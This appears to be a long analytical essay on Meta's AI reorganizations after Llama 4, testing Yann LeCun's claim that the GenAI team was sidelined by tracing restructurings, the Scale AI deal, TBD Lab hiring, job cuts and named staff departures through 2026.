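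CNBC gave a different account of Al-Dahle's post after the split, but Axios had the memo. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* says Bloomberg later saw a second memo, from August, that also described Al-Dahle and Frenkel as the leaders of AGI Foundations. Al-Dahle therefore almost certainly kept Llama in May, though he had to share responsibility for it and no longer ran the products.

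This was a mild demotion. Seven weeks after the benchmark story broke, the head of the team that had sent Experimental Maverick to LMArena was still in charge of Meta's most important models, so if Zuckerberg had already lost confidence in everyone involved, he was slow to act on it.

Zuckerberg may have been waiting for replacements. He later said he was already meeting candidates for a new group, and Axios reported that Meta wanted smaller teams partly for flexibility as it added technical leaders. Removing Al-Dahle in May would have left Llama without a leader for some weeks. In the memo, Cox gave a more routine reason for the new structure, writing that it would "give each org more ownership" and reduce the teams' dependence on one another.

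### Scale AI and the new lab

*Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion in June for 49 percent of Scale AI, a price that values the whole company at about $29 billion. Wang joined Meta as part of the deal and became its first chief AI officer.

Patel and colleagues, who blamed Behemoth's failure partly on poor data, think Zuckerberg invested in Scale to fix that. They expected Wang to bring many of Scale's best engineers, especially from SEAL, its model-testing lab, which helped create the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The tests they have in mind are the ones engineers use to guide a model's training, not the launch-post scores disputed in the LMArena row. They think the deal reflected Zuckerberg's harsh judgment of GenAI's competence and had nothing to do with its honesty.

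Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June put everyone in AI under Wang, who was new to Meta. According to the text Goldman obtained, Meta Superintelligence Labs would include "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", plus a new lab for the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, would run products and applied research. GenAI's successors and LeCun's lab now both reported to Wang, so on paper the successors had fared no worse.

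The Llama team kept Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and the new lab got all later models. A team in this position can see that its project has no future, even if its chief executive says he is excited about the next two releases.

None of the eleven recruits Zuckerberg named came from GenAI. Jackson counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. Joel Pobar, the engineer from Anthropic, had previously worked at Meta for more than a decade, according to the Bloomberg story in NDTV's *Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Zuckerberg gave the recruits space around his own office on the Menlo Park campus. The Information reported that staff needed special badge privileges to pass the two layers of security there.

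### How many insiders joined TBD Lab

The new lab became TBD Lab. By 7 August, when The Wall Street Journal described it, the lab was also leading work on the next version of Llama. According to PYMNTS's *Meta’s New TBD Lab to Lead Development of Next Llama*, the Journal counted at least 18 researchers from OpenAI in the lab, along with several from Google and nine Meta employees transferred from infrastructure teams.

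A list of 44 members that circulated on X in July gives similar proportions. The person who posted it attributed it to an anonymous Meta employee. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* repeats its figures of 40 percent from OpenAI, 20 percent from DeepMind and 15 percent from Scale. Forty percent of 44 is about 18, the same as the Journal's minimum, so the list is probably roughly right. On this list, about 11 people came from elsewhere, including Anthropic, Apple and Meta itself.

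If both counts are correct, at most a handful of the people who built Llama 4 were in the lab's first intake. Even the nine transfers from infrastructure teams may not have been among those builders, because such teams maintain the computing systems that models run on, and some or all of the nine may never have belonged to GenAI.

The lab was still small in September, when Reuters reporter Jaspreet Singh quoted Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, describing it as "a few dozen" people who would try to reach the frontier over the next one to two years. Most of GenAI's researchers could not have joined a group of that size even if Zuckerberg had thought well of all of them.

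### The end of AGI Foundations

Wang dissolved AGI Foundations on 19 August, less than three months after Cox created it. His memo divided Meta Superintelligence Labs into TBD Lab, FAIR, a products and applied research group under Friedman, and an infrastructure group under Aparna Ramani. Field, who read the memo, reported in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* that Wang would move the AGI Foundations staff into one of these four groups. Friedman's group also took in the existing teams for the assistant, voice, media and developer tools. Capital Brief reported that TBD Lab was expected to have several outsiders as leads, including Jack Rae, Ruoming Pang and Jiahui Yu, who had worked at Google, Apple and OpenAI.

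Most former GenAI staff kept a job in the division, and some may have gone to TBD Lab. Their leaders did less well. Capital Brief, citing Bloomberg, reported that Al-Dahle and Frenkel would report to Wang and work on "strategic MSL initiatives," the kind of phrase companies often use for executives whose jobs have disappeared.

Frenkel probably had a real post, though. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* names him as co-leader of the infrastructure group with Ramani. The two accounts are compatible if infrastructure was his strategic initiative. Infrastructure matters at a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centers, so at least one senior GenAI figure seems to have kept real authority.

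No similar post turned up for Al-Dahle. When Airbnb hired him as chief technology officer in January 2026, it praised him in its announcement for founding GenAI and launching Llama but did not mention any later work at Meta. Hayes had already left AI to run Threads, Meta's rival to X, and that move does not look like a punishment.

Meta's official explanation for the reorganization was again speed. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Wang admitted in an email to staff that reorganizations can be disruptive, but wrote that this one would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term". Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the new structure and a temporary hiring freeze "mundane", the sort of thing a company does after it has "brought a number of new people on board".

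Stone's explanation is plausible. Bloomberg's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) also described the change as an attempt to get more out of the expensive new hires. Once Zuckerberg had recruited dozens of people to build models, he had two teams for the same job, and it would have been strange to keep the one whose last model had disappointed him. But this doesn't explain why he decided in June to hire the new people.

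According to Capital Brief, The New York Times reported around the same time that Meta would abandon Behemoth, AGI Foundations' biggest project, after disappointing tests.

The Next Web (2026) is probably wrong that poor results from a model code-named Avocado contributed to the end of AGI Foundations. It also says Avocado was TBD Lab's model, and TBD Lab was only weeks old when Wang dissolved AGI Foundations. It is hard to see how the new lab could have trained a model, tested it against Google's and found it worse in that time, or why Wang would then have closed the older team instead.

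### The October job cuts

On 22 October Wang announced that Meta would cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reports that the cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, which was still hiring. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) notes that many of Meta's highest-paid recruits worked in TBD Lab.

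Meta had concluded that its older AI teams were too bureaucratic. In the memo, which Axios saw, Wang wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". He called the people affected talented, and Meta expected most of them to find other jobs inside the company.

If the division had 3,000 to 5,000 people, Meta cut between one in eight and one in five of its jobs. Former GenAI staff must have been among those affected, since Wang had moved them into the groups he was now shrinking. But the cuts also hit FAIR, which had not helped build Llama 4. They separated the newcomers from everyone else much more clearly than they separated GenAI from the rest of Meta, so they are poor evidence that Zuckerberg was retaliating against the Llama team.

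Axios connected the overhaul to Zuckerberg's opinion of the existing staff's work. It reported that several months earlier he had grown concerned that Meta's AI efforts "weren't leading to needed breakthroughs or improved performance", and that this had led to the reorganization, the launch of TBD Lab and the expensive hiring that coincided with the Scale deal. This is close to LeCun's account, but Axios gives weak results as the cause and doesn't mention misleading scores.

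Five days after the cuts, Meta put Vishal Shah, who had run its metaverse project for four years, in charge of AI products under Friedman, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025). In five months, GenAI's old product work had passed from Al-Dahle to Hayes, then to Friedman, and then to Shah.

### How well "sidelined" fits

LeCun's account closely fits what happened to the people who built Llama. In April 2025 they were responsible for the models that Meta's whole AI effort depended on. By late August their unit no longer existed, a small group, mostly outsiders, had taken over their program, and Al-Dahle had no team that anyone outside Meta could identify.

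Later events made GenAI's loss of Zuckerberg's confidence look permanent. On 8 April 2026, Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first major model, Muse Spark, which replaced Llama in both name and use. Meta kept it closed, unlike the Llama models, according to The Next Web. Meta said its new models were meant to help it catch up after Llama 4 had fallen far behind, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Murphy reported that Muse Spark used GenAI's old infrastructure and some of its data, but this reuse doesn't show that the team had any say in what happened next.

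The word fits the product staff much less well. They lost one boss after another, and the October cuts affected them too, but Meta still needed people to build the assistant and add AI features to its apps. Muse Spark now powers that assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Meta's smart glasses. If GenAI was meant to put AI into Meta's products, as Zuckerberg said when he created it, much of its work continued under other names.

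LeCun's wording also makes GenAI's fate sound more unusual than it was. Even if TBD Lab had 50 people and the whole division only 3,000, fewer than 2 percent of Meta's AI staff worked on its main models. The rest, including LeCun, did not. But GenAI's model builders lost responsibility for those models, along with their organization's name and their own leadership, while FAIR had never had that responsibility and kept its name and its own leadership.

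A fair version of LeCun's claim is that Zuckerberg took the main models away from GenAI and broke up the organization, but kept much of its staff and its product work. LeCun said "basically", and his version is good enough as a loose summary over lunch.

### How much a reorganization proves at Meta

Meta reorganizes its AI staff so often that a single change is weak evidence of anything. In June 2022 it broke up its central AI group and spread the teams across its products, and Jerome Pesenti, who had run AI for four years, left. Heath reported in *Meta head of ai jerome pesenti to depart in reorg* that Bosworth said the aim was to "leverage the newest AI technology at scale". Eight months later Zuckerberg gathered people from across the company into GenAI, and in January 2024 he brought GenAI closer to FAIR. Nearly every time, the company said it wanted to move faster or make better use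 of its technology. Outsiders can't learn much from that explanation, because it applies equally well to centralizing and decentralizing.

Meta had been reorganizing its AI teams roughly once a year, but after Llama 4 it reorganized them three times in the twelve weeks from 27 May to 19 August 2025. The Information counted four restructurings in six months. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told Goldman that he wasn't worried, because upheaval "comes with the territory" in a field moving this quickly.

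Wang became the subject of similar speculation in March 2026, when Meta created an applied AI engineering organization under Maher Saba, a vice president from Reality Labs, its headset and glasses division. Saba would report to Bosworth, not Wang. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* describes two teams, one for interfaces and tools and the other for tasks, data collection and evaluations.

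Some reports took this to mean that Wang was losing control. The suspicion was reasonable, because Scale had been known for data and evaluation, and Zuckerberg was giving much of both to another executive. But the memo presented the unit as a "data engine" to improve Meta's models, and eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models* cites a report that the unit would work closely with Wang's division. *Meta’s new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026) says Meta didn't respond when asked how the team would function.

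Later events have not supported the suspicion. Muse Spark came out a month later, with Wang still in charge of the lab that made it. In October 2026, on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, he and Zuckerberg both described how they had started Meta Superintelligence Labs. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, presented their account as the story of how Wang won Zuckerberg's trust. Public warmth is weak evidence, since Zuckerberg was just as cheerful about Llama 4 in April 2025, but Wang had also kept his title and control of his models.

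Larger changes at Meta can also have little to do with anyone's performance. *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the company laid off 8,000 people and reassigned 7,000 others to AI teams in mid-2026. Those reassignments don't show that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in each of the 7,000.

LeCun inferred from GenAI's breakup that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the team. This inference is stronger than the one people drew about Wang, because it doesn't depend only on changes to the organization chart. Zuckerberg spent enormous sums hiring people from rival companies to take over GenAI's central task, and he left GenAI's founder without a comparable job. It would be very odd to do that to a team he still trusted to build a leading model. But he could have done the same if he thought its engineers were honest and had built a mediocre model.

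## Who left, before and after the interview

LeCun said that people had already left GenAI after its breakup and that "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave", as The Decoder quotes him. His previous sentence was about GenAI, so this section counts only people who worked there. News stories name many people who have left Meta's AI teams since Llama 4, but only three clearly or probably came from GenAI. Chaya Nayak and Loredana Crisan left before the interview, and Ahmad Al-Dahle's move became public twelve days after it.

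| Person and role | Reported | Unit | Destination or stated reason | From GenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joelle Pineau, head of FAIR | April 2025 | FAIR | Personal; the time was right | No |
| Chaya Nayak, nine years at Meta | August 2025 | Generative AI | None given to the Financial Times | Yes |
| Loredana Crisan, ten years at Meta | August 2025 | Generative AI | None given to the Financial Times | Probably |
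| Rishabh Agarwal, research scientist | August 2025 | Unclear | Wanted "a different kind of risk" | Unclear |
| Rohan Varma | August 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs, outside TBD Lab | None given | Unclear |
| Ethan Knight, machine-learning scientist | August 2025 | TBD Lab | None given | No, new recruit |
| Avi Verma, formerly of OpenAI | August 2025 | Never started | None given | No, new recruit |
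| Yuandong Tian, research director | October 2025 | FAIR | Job cuts | No |
| Ahmad Al-Dahle, founder of GenAI | January 2026 | GenAI, then no team | Airbnb, to work on products | Yes |
| Emily Dalton Smith, head of product | June 2026 | AI for Work | None given | No sign of it |
| Andrew Tulloch, researcher | September 2026 | TBD Lab | None given | No, new recruit |
| Rohit Patel, director | October 2026 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Founded a company, Ndoc | Unclear |

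Three people are not "a lot", but this list is only a minimum. Reporters write about executives and famous researchers, while most engineers leave without anyone outside the company noticing.

### The eleven authors of the first Llama

The best-known statistic about Llama departures is irrelevant to LeCun's claim. In May 2025, Business Insider reported in *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent* that, according to LinkedIn, eleven of the fourteen people credited on the first Llama paper had left Meta. Only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar remained. McKay expressed this as 78 percent at the top of *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*, a story about the splitting of GenAI. A quick reader would have thought that GenAI had lost most of its staff.

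But FAIR built the first Llama, and all eleven had left before Llama 4 came out, so Zuckerberg's reaction to its leaderboard score didn't cause their departures. Seven left in the first half of 2023, three of them in June. Eric Hambro left that November, Aurélien Rodriguez and Baptiste Rozière in the summer of 2024, and Naman Goyal in February 2025. Five of the eleven ended up at Mistral, a French start-up that two of them co-founded. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, cites an earlier report that many of the Llama researchers left after a fight over computing power with another Meta research team, which was building a rival model that Meta later dropped.

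Two of the eleven are borderline cases. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists Rodriguez and Rozière among its core contributors, so they had probably worked in GenAI or closely with it. They left in July and August 2024, just as Meta finished Llama 3. Fortune (2024) reported that at least three high-level AI employees had already left Meta within a few weeks that spring to strike out on their own, among them Devi Parikh, a senior director of generative AI.

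LeCun gave no starting date for "a lot of people have left". If he was counting from 2023, the claim is easily true but has little to do with Zuckerberg losing confidence. He more likely meant people who left after the sidelining, since he had just mentioned it.

The Llama authors are still useful as a measure of how quickly AI researchers change jobs when nobody has sidelined them over a failed model. After 27 months Meta had kept 3 of the 14, or 21 percent. That is about what would remain if half of those still there left every year:

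14 × 0.5^(27/12) ≈ 2.9

The rate is too high to apply to GenAI as a whole. The group had only fourteen people, and they had just written one of the most influential papers in the field, so investors and rival labs wanted them. But their departures do show that a Meta team can lose much of its staff without the cause LeCun gives.

### FAIR's researchers and the new recruits

Pineau announced her departure days before the release, and some people took it as a verdict on Llama 4. But she ran FAIR, not GenAI, and she gave Goldman a standard reason for leaving, that "the time was simply right for me personally to refocus my energy". Former colleagues were gloomier, telling Goldman that FAIR had been losing computing power and attention to GenAI for years. By their account, people were leaving FAIR partly because Zuckerberg favoured GenAI, which is nearly the reverse of what LeCun described nine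 months later. Tian, who also worked at FAIR, lost his job in the October cuts.

Knight and Verma, by contrast, were among the people Zuckerberg hired to replace GenAI's model builders. Field reported at the end of August 2025 that Knight was the only person who had left TBD Lab. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025) reports that Verma, who came from OpenAI, went through Meta's onboarding but never turned up for his first day.

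Tulloch's case is easier to misread because he had worked at Meta for 11 years, but he left in 2023 and missed the whole Llama 4 episode. Meta later rehired him with a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, according to CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*, and he resigned less than a year after returning. A source told Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new family of open models. Nobody has explained why he left.

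These exits don't count towards LeCun's total, but they weaken the inference people draw from it. Zuckerberg had personally courted the recruits and promised them computing power, and some of them left anyway. Murphy and colleagues report that Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, threatened to return to OpenAI within days of joining Meta and signed the paperwork to do so. He stayed, and Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist. (Meta says he had been the scientific lead from the start.) Since people in Meta's most favoured group left or threatened to, a GenAI engineer could have considered leaving without being out of favour.

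### The August departures

The best evidence that GenAI staff left before the interview comes from the last days of August 2025, just after Wang dissolved AGI Foundations. Murphy and colleagues reported that more than half a dozen long-serving employees had announced in recent days that they were leaving. They named two, Nayak and Crisan, and described both as generative AI staff. TipRanks, summarizing a Business Insider story, reported at least eight departures from Meta Superintelligence Labs in under two months. The two counts certainly overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

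Nayak is the clearer case. The Llama 3 paper lists her as a core contributor, a label for people who worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration. The only evidence for Crisan is the Financial Times's description. GenAI had been split for three months by then, and the newspaper doesn't say what she had worked on, so she may have had little to do with the models. She still counts as probable because LeCun spoke of the entire organization, not just the Llama team.

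Agarwal is harder to classify. He joined Meta in April 2025, the month Llama 4 was released, and Field reports that he never took a role in TBD Lab. He may have spent his time at Meta in GenAI and AGI Foundations, but he had hardly any time to work on Llama 4 before it came out. When he left, he described Zuckerberg and Wang's pitch as "incredibly compelling", so he at least didn't present himself as a casualty.

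According to TipRanks, most of the eight were veterans who had helped build Meta's core AI infrastructure, and the rest were newer hires. This partly supports LeCun, since more veterans than newer hires left, but the people who built infrastructure may not have worked in GenAI.

Meta responded that "some attrition is normal for any organisation of this size" and that most of those leaving had been there for years. The company evidently meant to reassure people that its expensive recruits were staying. But LeCun was talking about long-serving employees, so the second point helps his case more than Meta's.

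The first half is fair, because eight people are a small part of the workforce involved. *The Llama 4 Herd* lists its contributors alphabetically by first name, with more than sixty names from the start of the list through Andrei. LeCun said "a lot", not "most", and as a member of the same division he would have known about exits that reporters missed. His claim is probably true in the loose way people talk about their workplace. The public record alone supports the weaker claim that several experienced people left soon after the reorganization and that at least one of them had been central to Llama.

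It is also uncertain why they left when they did. They announced it within about ten days of Wang's memo, as one would expect if the reorganization had pushed them out. The mood among staff can't have helped. Mimansa Jaiswal, a Meta research scientist, joked on X, "One more reorg and everything will be fixed." But technology companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that employees receive in instalments, and people who have already decided to leave often wait for the next one. Resignations in the same week may therefore reflect decisions made months apart.

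### Al-Dahle moves to Airbnb

Airbnb announced on 14 January 2026 that Al-Dahle was joining that day as its chief technology officer. He would oversee its engineering and data science teams, according to Bloomberg Law's *Airbnb Hires Meta’s Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026). His predecessor, Ari Balogh, had stepped aside in December after seven years. In an email to staff that Airbnb published, chief executive Brian Chesky wrote that he had known Al-Dahle for a couple of years.

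Al-Dahle explained the move in posts that day. On LinkedIn he wrote that some of the most exciting work now "won't just be building more powerful models" but building products that change how people experience the real world. He described Airbnb as one of the few companies operating where technology meets the physical world on a global scale, and added, "That's where I want to be." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Airbnb Taps Ex-Meta GenAI Chief Al-Dahle as CTO* quotes these remarks and his defence of releasing Llama openly, which he said had shown that openness can speed up a whole industry. On X he thanked "Mark and Meta's leadership team for the opportunity", according to Gairola's *Airbnb Names Meta's Llama Architect Ahmad Al-Dahle As CTO* (2026).

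The quoted posts don't complain about Zuckerberg or mention Llama 4's reception. That is very weak evidence of anything, because hardly anyone criticizes a powerful former boss in a farewell post. His stated reason is believable. Before joining Meta he worked on the iPhone's display, the first Apple Watch and Apple's self-driving car project, so a job that combines software with physical things suits him.

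Al-Dahle's explanation is also what one might expect from someone who no longer had any models to build. Murphy and colleagues had noted in August that he was not in charge of any team. His explanation and LeCun's are compatible, since he may sincerely have found products more interesting than models, and even more so after Zuckerberg gave the models to Wang. A chief technology officer's job also offered him far more authority than "strategic initiatives" did.

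Some coverage obscured this background. Bloomberg Law called him Meta's head of generative AI in its headline, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote that he had "most recently" led the generative AI group. But GenAI had not existed under that name for more than seven months. Readers could have concluded that Airbnb had hired away the current head of Meta's main AI effort.

LeCun's forecast is less impressive than its timing suggests, because he may have already heard that someone was leaving. The most senior person in GenAI was gone within two weeks of the forecast's publication, but LeCun had made it earlier, probably in December, since Heikkilä describes in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* finding him at the restaurant between two plastic Christmas trees. Airbnb's vacancy also opened that month. Companies seldom fill such a post in a fortnight, so Chesky and Al-Dahle were almost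 certainly talking by the time the interview appeared, and perhaps before the lunch. There is no evidence that LeCun knew about this, but he could have heard it from colleagues and been passing on news rather than making a prediction.

LeCun publicly congratulated Al-Dahle the same day. He welcomed him to the "club of recent Meta diaspora", wrote that running GenAI had been "no small feat", and credited him with jump-starting an industry by releasing Llama 2 and its successors openly. He also repeated that he had not been involved in GenAI or Llama himself. The message was warm, even though LeCun had just told the Financial Times that the same organization's results were fudged. He may have been polite, or he may not have held Al-Dahle personally responsible for the scores, which would fit his decision to name nobody in the interview.

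### The rest of 2026

Later exits add little to the case. The most relevant is Patel's, in October 2026. According to Press.pl's *Rohit Patel przestał być dyrektorem Meta AI. Od Zuckerberga odchodzą kolejne osoby*, he had spent eight years at Meta and was a director in Meta Superintelligence Labs when he left to found Ndoc, which is developing a simpler, AI-based replacement for programs such as Word, Excel and PowerPoint. He was at Meta throughout GenAI's existence, so he may well have worked in it. But Meta Superintelligence Labs had also absorbed FAIR and other teams, and his last job title doesn't show which team he came from. Even if he came from GenAI, he left more than a year after its breakup, which looks more like an ordinary departure to start a company than a delayed reaction to Llama 4.

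Press.pl mentions Patel alongside three other people who recently left: Tulloch, Dalton Smith and Joel Kaplan, who ran global affairs and did not work in AI development. Dalton Smith had been at Meta since 2015 and led product for "AI for Work", part of the company's restructuring around AI agents. The News International's *Meta’s top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story, reports that she left only months after taking that post. It does not connect her to GenAI. People leave a company of Meta's size every week, and these four had little in common beyond working there, so the list is weak evidence of a wider exodus.

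No other prominent GenAI veteran appeared in news of departures from Meta by early December 2026. Others may have left without coverage, since most of GenAI's engineers were never prominent enough for a news story.

The people who stayed got even less coverage than those who left. Amir Frenkel and Connor Hayes, who took over parts of GenAI when Cox split it, both remained at Meta through GenAI's breakup and moved to other posts there. Touvron, who also worked on Llama 2, was still a research scientist at Meta in May 2025, when most of his original co-authors had been gone for almost two years. Goldman names Manohar Paluri as the vice president whose team inside GenAI took over the Llama work. Paluri does not appear in any of these departure stories, so he may have stayed or left without attracting attention. It is unclear how many of GenAI's senior people were still at Meta at the end of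 2026.

### What the forecast was worth

LeCun gave no number and no date, so almost any outcome would have made him right. Suppose that 500 people from the old GenAI were still at Meta on 2 January 2026, and that 15 percent of them would leave in a normal year. (Both figures are only for illustration.) By early December the expected number of departures would be:

500 × (1 − 0.85^(11/12)) ≈ 69

Sixty-nine people would have left even if everyone had been content, and most people would call that "a lot". To say something about GenAI in particular, LeCun would have had to predict that its people would leave faster than Meta's other AI staff.

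Meta does not appear to have published a retention rate for GenAI, so nobody can say how many of the departures were normal turnover. Normal turnover was probably high, because researchers now move quickly between the big labs. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, returned to OpenAI in early 2026, and joined Meta that August. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes him as the latest leading researcher to move between several rivals. Researchers who had worked on Llama would have had offers from these companies whatever Zuckerberg thought of them. Investors were also funding new AI companies, including LeCun's.

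Meta's layoffs also make it harder to tell which departures fit LeCun's account. His wording suggests people who chose to leave, but others lost their jobs in the October 2025 cuts or the much larger ones of mid-2026.

Still, LeCun's forecast would have looked wrong if GenAI's leaders had all kept good jobs at Meta through 2026. Instead, the organization's founder, the most important person the forecast covered, left almost immediately. LeCun may have known about that departure in advance, and there isn't enough evidence to credit him with foresight beyond that one case.

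### How to count properly

The Llama 3 paper is a good starting point for a real test, because Meta drew up its contributor list in July 2024, before anyone knew how Llama 4 would turn out. Picking people from this list avoids the main problem with news stories, which usually mention people because they left. The paper also separates core contributors from other contributors, who worked on the model for at least a fifth of the project.

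To measure GenAI's departure rate, a researcher would first exclude everyone who had left before 5 April 2025 or had worked in FAIR or on general infrastructure. They would then record where each remaining person worked on a few fixed dates, such as the day of the release, the day of the interview and a year after the interview, and count resignations separately from layoffs. Ideally, they would compare the rate with that of AI staff of similar seniority at Meta who had nothing to do with Llama. If both groups lost people equally fast, GenAI's treatment probably made little difference.

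The groups would have to be fairly large. If 30 percent of Llama's builders left in a year against 20 percent of the others, with 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be:

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 200) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

A gap of ten points would then be more than twice the standard error and unlikely to be chance. With 20 people in each group, the standard error rises to nearly 14 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. A dozen names from the newspapers are too few to settle the question, even if all of them had worked in GenAI.

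The Llama 4 list is closer to LeCun's "everyone who was involved", but it is less reliable. It came out in January 2026, after the first wave of departures, and at least one name appears twice. Neither Al-Dahle nor Frenkel is in his alphabetical place, so the list may leave out senior managers, the people Zuckerberg had most reason to blame. It still overlaps a good deal with the Llama 3 list. Seven of the first eleven core contributors to Llama 3 are also on the Llama 4 list. Al-Dahle is one of the four who aren't, although he led the release. Most of the Llama 3 team therefore seems to have stayed long enough to be worth tracking.

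Business Insider used LinkedIn profiles to do this kind of count for the first Llama paper's fourteen authors. Doing it for a few hundred people would be tedious but wouldn't require a source inside Meta.
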